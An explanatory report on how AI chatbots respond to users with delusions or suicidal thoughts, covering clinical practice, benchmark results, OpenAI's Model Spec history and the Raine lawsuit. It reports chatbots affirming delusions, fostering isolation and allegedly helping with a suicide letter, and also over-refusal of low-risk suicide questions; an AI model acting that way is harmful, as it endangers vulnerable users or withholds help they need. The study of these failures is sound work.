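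The first experiment had enough participants to detect a halving of the effect, but it could have missed smaller losses. Participants rated their belief straight after the exchange, and they were people who had signed up for an online study and could write a coherent account of their views. Most of the theories they named were about public events, which a language model's training data covers extensively, whereas it contains nothing about a private matter such as whether a particular user's sister is reading his messages.

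### How therapists treat delusions

A delusion by definition withstands contrary evidence, so presenting facts is unlikely to change it. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service, instead recommends cognitive behavioural therapy for people with psychosis, usually alongside medication and over at least 16 one-to-one sessions. In its 2014 guideline, NICE says the therapy should help people link their thoughts, feelings and actions to their symptoms, and re-evaluate for themselves the perceptions, beliefs or reasoning involved.

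A therapist avoids endorsing a delusion because doing so would be dishonest and would strengthen the belief, since the patient would take a professional's agreement as new evidence. If the therapist later expresses doubt, the patient has good reason to ask what changed or who influenced the therapist.

Flat contradiction fails in a different way. By the time someone reaches a therapist, relatives have usually told them many times that the belief is false. Another denial adds no information, and it leads the patient to see the therapist as one more person who won't listen, or possibly as part of the plot. Arguing also gives the patient practice in defending the belief. And a denial can sound as if it covers the whole experience, even though the fear is real and so, in their way, are any voices the person hears.

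The therapist starts by asking when the person first noticed what they describe, what was going on in their life then, and how sure they are, from 0 to 100. Suppose a man is 90% sure that strangers on his bus are following him. The therapist might ask what else could explain seeing the same faces, and he might acknowledge that people who live nearby catch the same bus. They could then agree on a test, such as taking a bus at another hour. Beforehand, he would say which faces he expects to see, and they would agree on what each result would mean, because people can reinterpret almost any result to fit a delusion in hindsight. If the faces don't appear, his certainty may drop to 75%, which counts as progress.

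This approach doesn't require the therapist to feign agreement or even neutrality. If a patient asks, "Do you believe me?", the therapist can honestly say something like "I believe you're frightened, and I see the cause differently." Daniel Freeman and colleagues reported in 2021 that a therapy of this kind reduced patients' conviction in persecutory delusions more than a similar amount of friendly conversation did.

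Therapists do challenge delusions, but slowly, with the patient's help, and after making sure that the patient is safe. A chatbot therefore doesn't have to choose between challenging a delusion and leaving it alone. The arguments about honesty and harm to third parties still apply fully, and the case for restraint mostly affects how a chatbot should challenge a delusion.

### Hopeless beliefs

The belief that "everyone would be better off without me" is usually less fixed than a delusion. It tends to come and go with mood, and the person may already half doubt it. It can also be far more urgent. According to Klonsky and May's Three-Step Theory of suicide, pain together with hopelessness produces the desire to die. The desire grows stronger when the pain outweighs the person's connections to others, and an attempt becomes possible when the person also has the capability. Believing that one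 is a burden matters in this theory because it affects both hopelessness and connection. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht et al., 2025) used the theory to script its simulated suicidal users.

Clinicians put the person's safety before the question of whether the belief is true. They ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide, since research has not supported the fear that asking plants the idea. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE tells staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide. It recommends working with the person to understand their needs, and describes a safety plan that staff and the person can write together. The plan lists the person's warning signs, things that have helped them cope, people and places that can distract them, people who can help, and professional contacts. It also covers how to make their surroundings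 safer.

A clinician shouldn't agree with the belief, but replying "that's not true, lots of people love you" often goes badly too, because it invites the person to defend the belief and spend the conversation arguing for their own death. It can also sound like a refusal to hear how bad things are.

Many therapists accept the person's pain but question the conclusion drawn from it. They might say that the past month sounds exhausting, and that exhaustion can make a person feel like a weight on everyone. They might then ask, "If your sister felt like this, would you want her to ring you, or would you find it a burden?" Most people would want the call. That answer is harder to dismiss because the counterevidence comes from the person's own life. The question may also make advice to phone a friend easier to accept.

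Of the four kinds of false premise, a depressed person's belief that others would be better off without them is the hardest to justify leaving unchallenged. The harm is grave, the person may be waiting to see whether anyone objects, and the mood can pass within days. Model error is also less of a worry, since a depressed person is very likely a poor judge of this.

### What a chatbot lacks

A therapist has a patient's referral, history and perhaps a relative's account of the past few weeks, while a chatbot has only what the user typed and sometimes a stored summary of earlier chats. It can't notice that someone has stopped washing or speaks in a monotone. If it proposes a test of a belief, it has to rely on the user's account of what happened. Without supervision, such a test can easily turn into collecting evidence for the belief, which is close to what ChatGPT allegedly helped Stein-Erik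 Soelberg do with his receipts.

According to Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, the announcement of a study of leading models, ethical codes, mandated reporting laws and evidence-based crisis protocols govern human therapists but not these systems. A therapist who fears for a patient's mother can also call someone, which a chatbot usually can't do, even if it tells the user otherwise.

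A less obvious difference is the amount of contact. A therapist sees a patient for about an hour a week, but a chatbot is available at any hour. An open question about a delusion may be harmless in a clinic, but with a chatbot it can lead to six hours of elaboration. Copying a therapist's curiosity without the time limit could make things worse, so a chatbot should probably explore a delusion less than a clinician would and refer the user sooner to somebody who can see them in person.

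Chatbots have some advantages in calming a user down. They are available at three in the morning, don't tire of the subject, and have no shared family history with the user. But these advantages do little to help a chatbot find out whether a belief is true, such as a user's belief that their sister is spying on them.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose a man writes that his sister is spying on him through his phone. He says she knew where he was on Saturday even though he never told her, and he wants help proving that she is spying.

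An agreeing reply might begin, "You're right to be concerned. Her knowing your location is a serious red flag", and then offer a log for recording her suspicious behaviour. This would feel supportive and do what he asked. But if he is deluded, he now has a second opinion in his favour and a routine that will produce new evidence every day, because anyone watched closely enough will do something that looks odd. One of the scenarios that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues generated is similar. An adult fears the neighbours, the AI accepts that the threat is real and suggests being proactive, and the fear becomes a justification for harming them.

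A blunt denial might read, "Your sister is not spying on you. This is paranoia, and you should see a doctor." But the chatbot doesn't know whether she is spying. Relatives do track one another's phones, sometimes without permission and sometimes with permission that everybody has forgotten. If she is tracking him, the chatbot has told a man with a real complaint that he is ill. If she isn't, it has only repeated what he has heard before. A flat denial suited the claim about aircraft stealing thoughts in OpenAI's model answer, but a sister knowing where her brother was on Saturday is an ordinary event with several possible causes.

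A better reply would acknowledge the fear and leave the belief open:

> That sounds frightening, especially when it's someone in your family. I can't tell from here whether she's tracking you. She could have known in an ordinary way, like through a location setting you once shared or from a friend, so what happened on Saturday doesn't prove she is. Have you been sleeping? Is there someone you trust, other than her, who could go through this with you today? And have you had any thoughts of confronting her, or of hurting her or yourself?

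The reply acknowledges that he is scared and says plainly that his evidence falls short. It doesn't scold him for asking for a case against her, but it declines to build one. It asks about sleep because lack of sleep often accompanies mania and psychosis, and its last question covers the sister as well as him.

A small change of wording can make a sympathetic reply confirm a false belief. "It's frightening to be watched by your own sister" sounds kind, but it concedes that she is watching. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that included 20-turn conversations about delusional and conspiratorial ideas, human raters saw OpenAI's GPT-5 make this kind of mistake. One rater wrote that the model consistently challenged inaccurate claims but often said something short and apparently validating first. Another saw it redirect the user and reinforce the delusion "in one sentence".

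Even when worded well, the third reply has weaknesses. "I can't tell from here" is honest, but a frightened man may hear "it's possible". He may also take the location setting as the proof he was looking for. The reply suits only what he has said so far, and the chatbot should adjust to his next message. If he says she also puts thoughts in his head, the chatbot can say firmly that this can't happen and urge him more strongly to get medical help. If he plans to confront her tonight, her safety comes first. If he says that she has controlled his money for years and admits to tracking him, he may need a domestic abuse service more than a psychiatrist.

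### How often models go along

The largest attempt to measure this comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies how AI systems behave. In August 2026 it published the results of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users and 77 AI model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The users showed suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, while the rest are more exploratory.

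The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for an older group that included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. That is a large improvement in about two years, but a user's chance of having a delusion confirmed still depends heavily on which chatbot they use. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* adds that the Chinese models in the evaluation reinforced delusional thinking more often and were less likely to direct users to real people.

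Transluce accessed the older models only through the developer interface, because the companies had already removed them from their consumer apps. The versions that Soelberg and others talked to may have behaved differently. The simulated users are another limitation, though OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make them more lifelike. Transluce has disclosed that those two companies and Google DeepMind gave it special access under legal agreements. It chose hard cases on purpose, so the 36% figure does not estimate the share of real users whose delusions a model reinforces.

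Many of the remaining failures came when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that replies increasingly contain both help and harm, so a model may urge someone to seek support and then supply the worrying text anyway. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary factual errors, where far less is at stake.

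*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real chat logs from eighteen people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, for instance by feeding delusional thinking. The researchers selected 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, in which the original chatbot had behaved in ways they wanted to study. They fed each excerpt, message by message, to the model they were testing and had an automated judge score its replies. The table gives results in two of their five categories for three of the models and for the original replies.

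| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Discouraged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |

The drop from the first row overstates the progress, because the researchers chose those stretches of conversation for their bad replies. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, its figure for delusional content was 50.3%. The company's app may also have added instructions or memories that the test left out. The judge matched human annotators only about 78% of the time. And a model continuing a conversation that another model has already spoiled might never have reached that point by itself.

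Newer models were not always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1% of its replies, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a version of Grok 4.20 did worst, at about 70%. These failures probably don't come from an inability to recognize delusions. In a small set of experiments, *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) found that models correctly criticized a user's delusional claims out of context but affirmed the same claims in conversation.

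Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model in the last row of the table, produced less delusional content than GPT-5.4, yet it discouraged harm in only one reply in twenty. If a developer tested only for agreement with delusions, it would look like one of the safest models on the list, and the test would miss how rarely it discouraged users who talked of hurting someone.

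## How are the rules for self-harm conversations written?

A model can avoid endorsing delusions and still do almost nothing to discourage harm, as Qwen3.5-9B did, so developers write separate rules for self-harm. OpenAI has published several versions of its rules, and Adam Raine's parents base part of their lawsuit on the differences. Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with GPT-4o. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, his parents allege that OpenAI removed ChatGPT's protections for suicidal users in May 2024 and weakened them again in February 2025.

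Checking this requires knowing which rules a user could switch off. In May 2024, OpenAI separated hard rules from defaults, which both users and developers (businesses that build apps on OpenAI's models) could override. Since February 2025, it has labelled most sections of its rules with a level of authority, of which Platform was originally the highest. A User-level instruction can be overridden only if a user or developer explicitly asks for something else. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company renamed the top level Root in September 2025 and ranked it above its own system messages. Until then, a system message from OpenAI had as much authority as the ban on encouraging self-harm.

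| OpenAI text | Users and developers could not override | Users or developers could override |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm (OpenAI published no levels) | Nothing published |
| May 2024 | Don't encourage or enable self-harm (rule) | Let users feel heard, give crisis resources, don't change or quit the conversation (default) |
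| February 2025 | Same ban; say that help exists; urge immediate help if danger is imminent (Platform) | Be supportive, suggest further help when appropriate, never change or quit the conversation (User) |
| October 2025 | As in February, plus unstated suicide risk, delusions and mania (Root) | Same as February (User) |
| December 2025, ages 13 to 17 | Refuse self-harm role-play and help with hiding harm; involve trusted adults (OpenAI switches these on) | The adult defaults also apply |
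| August 2026 | No change to the self-harm ban announced | No change announced |

### The 2022 instruction to refuse

In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told reviewers to answer requests for "inappropriate content" with a refusal such as "I can't answer that". It defined the self-harm category as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts such as suicide or disordered eating.

Edelson PC read this rule as a ban on "any discussion of suicide or self-harm", including with users who say they feel suicidal. That reading is broader than the wording, which covers content that a user asks for. Fortune also described it in 2023 as a rule about requested content. A novelist who wants a suicide scene is asking for a depiction, but someone who writes "I don't want to be here any more" hasn't asked for any content. Reviewers may have refused both, and OpenAI's published extract contains no separate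 instruction for the second case.

The lawyers also describe the old rule as an instruction to "terminate conversations", but a refusal doesn't end a chat, because the user can type another message. The sample refusal offers a suicidal person no sympathy and no crisis line, so the protection OpenAI allegedly removed was fairly bleak.

### May 2024: a ban, and a default to stay

OpenAI included one sentence about self-harm in the rules of its first Model Spec: the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Among the defaults, it asked the assistant to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources when applicable. The assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" and should not pretend to know what the user was going through.

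*Raine v. OpenAI*, a publicity summary from the plaintiffs' side, calls staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban a secondary one. OpenAI ranked the ban higher. The ban was a rule and staying engaged was a default, so the ban prevailed wherever they conflicted.

The two rules also clash less than the complaint suggests, because an assistant can refuse to give someone information about suicide and keep talking to them. Edelson PC calls the rules an "unresolvable contradiction", but in OpenAI's approved replies from February 2025, the assistant does both. In one reply that OpenAI marked as wrong, the assistant begins by saying it isn't comfortable with the subject and proposes a different one. "Don't quit" therefore seems to have meant "don't abandon the person", though OpenAI never said what the assistant should do if the conversation itself was making someone worse.

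The first claim of a removal is about half right. OpenAI dropped the flat "I can't answer that" from its published rules and told the assistant to stay in the conversation, but it kept the ban on helping with self-harm and added crisis resources.

The 2024 draft had other conflicts that the lawyers could have used. One default limited refusals to a single sentence, which left no room for the support and resources that another default required. The exemption for transforming a user's own text applied "notwithstanding the rules". Read literally, that would have overridden the rule on self-harm.

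### February 2025: "Take extra care in risky situations"

In February 2025 OpenAI gave self-harm its own section, "Do not encourage self-harm", at Platform level. The ban kept its 2024 wording, but OpenAI added that the assistant should tell users they are not alone and that people and resources can help, and should always advise immediate help if a user is in imminent danger. All such advice had previously been in the defaults, so a user could in principle have told ChatGPT to leave it out. Users could no longer override the part that was now at Platform level.

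The new section was under a group heading, "Take extra care in risky situations", and the second alleged removal rests largely on that heading. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Edelson PC, point out that OpenAI also had a list headed "Do not generate disallowed content" and that self-harm wasn't on it. They conclude that OpenAI had "downgraded" the ban to merely taking care. This confuses the heading with the rules beneath it. They concede in the complaint itself that the ban was still there, and argue instead that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

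OpenAI introduced the disallowed-content list in February 2025. Before that, the self-harm ban shared a heading with the rule on information about weapons. Moving the ban to a separate section may have made it stricter. OpenAI let the assistant translate, summarize or correct most kinds of disallowed content if the user supplied the text, but said this exemption did not override its other policies. After the move, the exemption no longer applied to self-harm.

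Edelson PC also contrast the rule on copyright, which required the assistant to refuse, with the rule on suicide, which they say only required it to "take extra care". OpenAI gave both rules the same authority.

OpenAI put more emphasis on staying in the conversation. It changed "should not change or quit" to "should never change or quit", kept the rule at User level, and added several sentences on how to acknowledge feelings and praise the user's strengths. Edelson PC reduces this passage to three steps: acknowledge emotion, reassure, and continue the engagement. That summary fits only if "reassure" includes encouraging the user to seek further support.

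The paper then applies the three steps to a reply from five days before Adam's death. Adam had written that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he did not owe them survival and offered to help him write them a letter. The warm tone resembles what OpenAI's February rules asked for, but the same passage also required the assistant to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior", and the ban on encouraging self-harm took precedence over that passage. If the quotation is accurate, GPT-4o broke the rules.

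The plaintiffs also argue from timing. By their count, Adam had a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of them containing self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day and the share was 17%, so the number of such chats had risen from less than one a day to about 50. These figures are alarming, but they don't show that the new wording was the cause, because OpenAI's models can lag behind its Spec by months and Adam's own state was getting worse. They are much stronger evidence that there were warning signs for OpenAI to notice. OpenAI (2025) dated the next version of the Spec 11 April, the day he died, so no later published text can have affected his conversations.

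### What "imminent" covered

Another Platform-level section of the February version is headed "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, "imminent" meant happening "right that second", so ChatGPT could help with a suicide unless death was happening at that moment.

The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm applies whether or not the danger is imminent. When it is, the assistant should also try to prevent the harm without waiting for the user to ask, and should tell a suicidal user to get help immediately.

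The plaintiffs do have a narrower point, because OpenAI never defined "imminent". Its examples include a gas leak, a stranger lingering outside at night, and scaffolding that looks about to fall. In another example, an assistant watching a kitchen through a camera should stay silent when the cook walks away from a lit stove, and speak up only when the pan starts to smoke. Waiting for a clear sign makes sense in a kitchen, where constant warnings would be unbearable, but it is a bad model for suicide, because a suicidal person may not give one.

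Reviewers who had learned the word from these examples would hardly have applied it to someone planning to die in the summer. The assistant still had to tell that person that help existed, but the instruction to "gently encourage" further support was only a User-level default, to be followed "when appropriate". The February text never permitted ChatGPT to help with a less immediate suicide, but it required ChatGPT to do less to prevent one.

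The complaint also says a reasonable system would have alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. OpenAI's rules discouraged the model from doing either. In the example of the stranger outside, the assistant says in one reply that it is contacting the police, and OpenAI marked that reply as "overstepping".

### Asking users what they mean

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's rushed work on GPT-4o produced a Spec that "forbade asking users to clarify their intent". If so, ChatGPT had to refuse requests about suicide but could not ask users whether that was what they meant.

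The May 2024 text does not support this. OpenAI wrote that the assistant should ask clarifying questions "rather than guessing" when a user's request is very unclear. This was a default, but nothing ranked above it prevented such questions.

In February 2025, OpenAI did write a sentence like the one the lawyers describe, saying that the assistant "should never ask the user to clarify their intent" as a way of deciding whether to refuse. But that sentence is in the section on illicit behaviour, and OpenAI illustrated it with a question about the volume of a bomb. In the section on mental health, OpenAI told the assistant to help users "explore what they are experiencing", which is difficult without asking them questions.

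The lawyers also claim that an instruction to "assume best intentions" overrode every safety protocol, and that GPT-4o had been programmed to ignore the evidence accumulating in Adam's messages. In the February text, OpenAI limited the assumption of good intentions to matters outside its specific restrictions, which included one on self-harm. It also told the assistant to consider context and any available user history, and to treat earlier messages as still relevant when in doubt. GPT-4o may well have ignored the evidence, but OpenAI did not instruct it to do so in this text.

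A better criticism is that none of the approved replies to suicidal users that OpenAI published in February or October 2025 asks directly about suicidal thoughts, as clinicians do. The replies express sympathy, list crisis lines and sometimes offer to listen. A reviewer who had learned from one section never to probe a user's motives, and saw no such question in the other, could easily have concluded that a good reply doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts.

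### October 2025: risk that nobody states

On 27 October 2025, five days after the date the plaintiffs gave for filing their amended complaint, OpenAI published a revised Root-level section headed "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania". In a post on sensitive conversations that month, OpenAI said it had started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. Its existing work on suicide covered the most acute form of depression.

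The main addition on self-harm is that the assistant should respond in the same supportive way to people who never mention suicide if the context "strongly suggests a credible risk", for instance when someone says everyone might be better off if they went away for good. OpenAI's other example is a user who has lost their job, can't pay the rent, and asks where to buy an ordinary household item that could also be used for self-harm. In the approved reply, the assistant expresses concern and suggests a crisis line without naming a shop, while in the wrong one it sympathizes and then says where to buy the item.

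Assuming good intentions is dangerous in a case like this. The new rule addresses that danger, but it also means that people who have just lost their job and want the item because they are moving house will get a crisis message. OpenAI could have reduced this problem by having the assistant ask how the person was feeling and whether they were safe.

OpenAI also added a Root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The Raine complaint describes a reply of this kind. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had "seen it all".

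In the revision, OpenAI kept the User-level instruction never to change or quit the conversation, so it evidently did not accept the plaintiffs' view that this instruction was the problem.

### The under-18 principles

The Model Spec had no section for teenagers until December 2025, when OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced one for ages 13 to 17. The section is based on four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", to encourage offline relationships and support, to treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and to be open about what to expect. For adults, by contrast, OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes a balance between safety, helpfulness and autonomy.

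The principles for teenagers add to the adult rules. The assistant should refuse immersive role-play involving self-harm and should not help a teenager conceal harm. When "credible risks" arise, even if they are not imminent, the assistant should prioritize prevention and early intervention, according to OpenAI, and encourage the teenager to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults. If the risk is imminent, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

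A teenager can't turn these principles off by asking. According to a copy of the December text on the Chinese developer site CSDN, OpenAI says its system may tell the model to apply them in a particular conversation, using a level of instruction that only OpenAI can issue. The weak point is identifying teenagers. When OpenAI announced the principles, it was beginning to introduce software that predicts a user's age, and it said it would apply the teenage version when unsure. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users whom the system judges to be under 18, or who give an age between 13 and 17, now go automatically into a separate version of ChatGPT.

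With the Model Spec of 18 August 2026, OpenAI went beyond its ban on romantic role-play with teenagers. ChatGPT should now avoid romantic wording with them, should not foster their emotional reliance on it, and should not suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. This affects self-harm conversations indirectly, because a teenager who thinks of the chatbot as someone who loves them has less reason to tell a parent about thoughts of self-harm. OpenAI's notes on the update also mention clearer guidance on false premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". They announce no change to the self-harm ban or to the instruction to stay in the conversation, though they mention "a few other small changes".

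### A date months away

Suppose a user calmly writes in April that they have decided to end their life after their sister's wedding in September. They want help writing a letter to their family and don't want to hear about crisis lines.

Under the 2022 guidelines, a reviewer would probably have treated the letter as content that depicts or promotes suicide and written "I can't answer that". The published extract contains no instruction about the September plan.

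The ban on enabling self-harm in the May 2024 version probably covers the letter, but OpenAI didn't define "enable", and a reviewer might have argued that a letter is not a means of suicide. Under that version, the assistant should stay in the conversation and let the user feel heard. Mentioning crisis resources is only a default, so the assistant could have left them out because this user asked not to hear about them. If the user had asked the assistant to correct the spelling in a finished letter, the exemption for transforming text, read literally, would have required it to help.

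The February 2025 version closes both gaps. The exemption no longer covers self-harm, and the assistant must say that help is available even if the user doesn't want to hear it. But a September date is not imminent in the way that a gas leak or a smoking pan is, so the assistant has no clear duty to urge immediate help.

This version contains another conflict. OpenAI told the assistant to push back on requests that harm the user's interests while "remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". OpenAI was obviously thinking of business plans and essays, but the instruction has the same Platform-level authority as the self-harm ban. When two Platform-level principles conflict, the assistant should "default to inaction". That clearly rules out writing the letter, but it doesn't help with the rest of the conversation, since saying nothing more about September would also be inaction.

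The new wording from October 2025 changes little for this user, because it mostly helps people who only hint at suicide. But the section on real-world ties gives the assistant a reason to ask about the sister and encourage the user to talk to her.

The December 2025 principles change the answer considerably if the user is 15. A definite plan is a credible risk whatever its date, so the assistant should start prevention in April, encourage the user to tell a parent or another trusted adult, and refuse to help hide the plan. OpenAI has announced nothing since then that would change the answer for an adult or a teenager.

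Adam's case shows why the date should carry little weight. In its reply about the letter to his parents, ChatGPT allegedly asked whether he wanted to write it "before August", which suggests that a date about four months away had come up. He died five days later. People's plans change, so a rule that bases urgency on the date a user gives relies on information that may be wrong within days.

### Other developers' rules

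The other large developers had published less about self-harm by early 2026, and their rules are hard to compare because they appear in different kinds of documents.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is the closest to OpenAI's rules. It describes at length the values and judgement Anthropic wants the model to have. It has a short list of things Claude must never do, and helping with self-harm isn't on it. Anthropic leaves that subject mostly to Claude's judgement, within limits. A business that builds on Claude can't stop it from directing people to emergency services or giving basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only if there are no signs of risk, so the user with the September plan could not.

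Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the creative value of fiction against the possibility that the story is a cover for something else. Anthropic's own chat app is for adults only. Some Claude models can end abusive conversations, but Anthropic told them not to when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This instruction leaves the same uncertainty about September as OpenAI's text, though the uncertainty matters only if the user is also abusive.

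Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are mainly a list of outputs to avoid, including instructions for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Google says it takes educational, documentary, artistic and scientific purposes into account, which allows for some fiction. Because the guidelines cover what Gemini produces, they give little guidance on responding to a user who reveals a plan for self-harm but asks for nothing. Teenagers can use Gemini, with stricter content limits.

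Meta has gone furthest towards refusing to discuss self-harm with minors. In August 2025, after Reuters reported on leaked internal standards for its chatbots, Meta said it was training them not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources. This resembles the 2022 refusal, with a referral added. For adults, Meta's public rules mostly govern what people may do with its models. For example, the Llama licence prohibits using the models to promote self-harm.

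Users of Character.AI talk to invented characters, so nearly every conversation is fiction and an exception for fiction would exempt almost everything. The company bans content that promotes or glorifies self-harm, and shows users a crisis-line notice when it detects certain phrases. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters. ChatGPT would encourage a 15-year-old with a plan for September to tell a parent, and Meta would give them a list of expert resources. On Character.AI, they could not start the conversation without lying about their age.

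## Is it better to refuse, to keep talking or to redirect?

Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI chose different policies for 15-year-old users, and each policy can do harm. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide won't give out dangerous information, but someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts for the first time may feel abandoned. A stock message with a hotline number points towards human help, but the person may ignore it or take it as a refusal.

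A chatbot that keeps talking may replace human help. Laura Reiley, who shared her daughter Sophie Rottenberg's nearly 1,800-page ChatGPT log with NPR, believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to other people. A long conversation can also drift into helping the user with self-harm, as Adam Raine's parents allege happened with their son.

A chatbot can refuse, keep talking and redirect in the same reply, so the disagreement is mostly about which should dominate and what the chatbot should do once the user has ignored the crisis line number. The evidence is indirect because no published trial appears to have randomly assigned suicidal people to chatbots with different policies.

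### Which questions chatbots refuse

Refusing protects users only if the chatbot refuses the right requests. Ryan McBain of RAND, a non-profit research organization, and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for help with an attempt. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated, on a five-point scale, the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). They sorted the 9,000 replies into direct answers and everything else, which included refusals, vague replies and replies that only gave a referral.

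| Clinicians' risk rating | ChatGPT, direct answers | Claude, direct answers | Gemini, direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| High | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chatbots recognized the most dangerous questions but treated most of the others much alike. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, they were not significantly more or less likely to give a direct answer to low-, medium- or high-risk questions than to very-low-risk ones. ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions about how lethal different methods are. Yet ChatGPT frequently declined to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, though these are among the most useful things it could offer.

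Those models date from 2024. In March 2026 some of the same researchers asked newer versions of the three chatbots, as well as Grok and Llama, the same 30 questions. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consumer apps directly answered 48% of the high-risk questions and 5% of the very-high-risk ones. The underlying models were less strict without the apps' extra guardrails, so a business that builds on one of them can't assume that its product will be as strict as the app.

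In one of the 30 questions, a person says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. ChatGPT's app gave a direct answer 95 times out of 100, and Grok's app never did. Grok's underlying model answered directly every time when the researchers used it without the app, so something in the app was evidently blocking advice to the people who most needed it. Some of the blocked replies may still have included a referral. Ash, an app made for mental health support, was stricter still. When *Beyond Simulations*, a 2026 study, reused the questions, Ash never directly answered 20 of them. Clinicians had rated only 11 of the 30 as high or very high risk, so they had considered at least nine of those 20 less dangerous.

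Both RAND studies measure whether a chatbot answers, which is a rough guide to whether it helps. In one high-risk question, someone who feels they have exhausted all options asks whether suicide can be justified. A warm, firm "no" and a cold "sometimes" would both count as direct answers. Cantor and colleagues also point out that a refusal can itself do harm if it leaves the person without resources. The researchers asked every question with no conversation before it.

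### A model that stopped inviting people to talk

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) tested whole conversations in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They took seven risk factors from a review of 50 years of research: a past psychiatric hospital stay, a past suicide attempt, past suicidal thoughts, past self-injury without intent to die, a diagnosis of depression, hopelessness, and stressful events such as losing a job. They invented five clients, each of whom disclosed one factor per message in a different random order.

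Forty-three American therapists, three of them still trainees, played these clients and put the scripted disclosures into their own words. After each reply, the therapist recorded whether it named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the client to reach out to someone, gave a specific resource, and invited the client to say more. The model was OLMo-2-32b, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 with its training data and code. On academic tests it performs about as well as GPT-4o mini.

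Nearly all the replies were sympathetic, and nearly all encouraged the client to seek support. But only 14% of the 829 replies invited the client to keep talking, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% if it was the seventh disclosure, about a sixth of the chance if it was the first.

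The model also recognized risk unevenly. In replies to a first message, it named the risk an estimated 85% of the time when the client mentioned past self-injury, but only 27% when the client mentioned past suicidal thoughts. Recognition improved with further disclosures. Only 41% of all replies gave a specific resource, such as a named crisis line.

Judd and colleagues call the pattern withdrawal and warn that people who chose a chatbot to avoid stigma may feel rejected. That is plausible, but the raters were therapists, and nobody asked suicidal users how the replies felt. Every message added a risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of disclosing more from the effect of a longer conversation. The clients followed a script whatever the model wrote, which a real person wouldn't do. The researchers tested one fairly weak model with five of the 5,040 possible orders of risk factors.

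It is also unclear how much an invitation to keep talking helps. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and reported in 2024 that 30 of them credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. Some people therefore feel a chatbot has helped them through a crisis, but we can't tell from the survey how they would have fared without it. Because it covered only current users, the survey also excluded anyone who had died or stopped using Replika.

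### People who call and people who are told to call

The evidence that crisis lines help comes from people who called them. In 2007, Madelyn Gould and colleagues published a study of 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines. Callers were less suicidal by the end of the call, and among those the researchers could reach again, hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling over the next few weeks. The study had no comparison group, so some of this improvement might have happened anyway.

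Evidence on deaths is harder to get. According to *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014), most researchers have compared suicide rates in areas with and without crisis services, or in the same area before and after a service opened. Many other things also differ between areas and change over time, so the effect of the services is hard to isolate.

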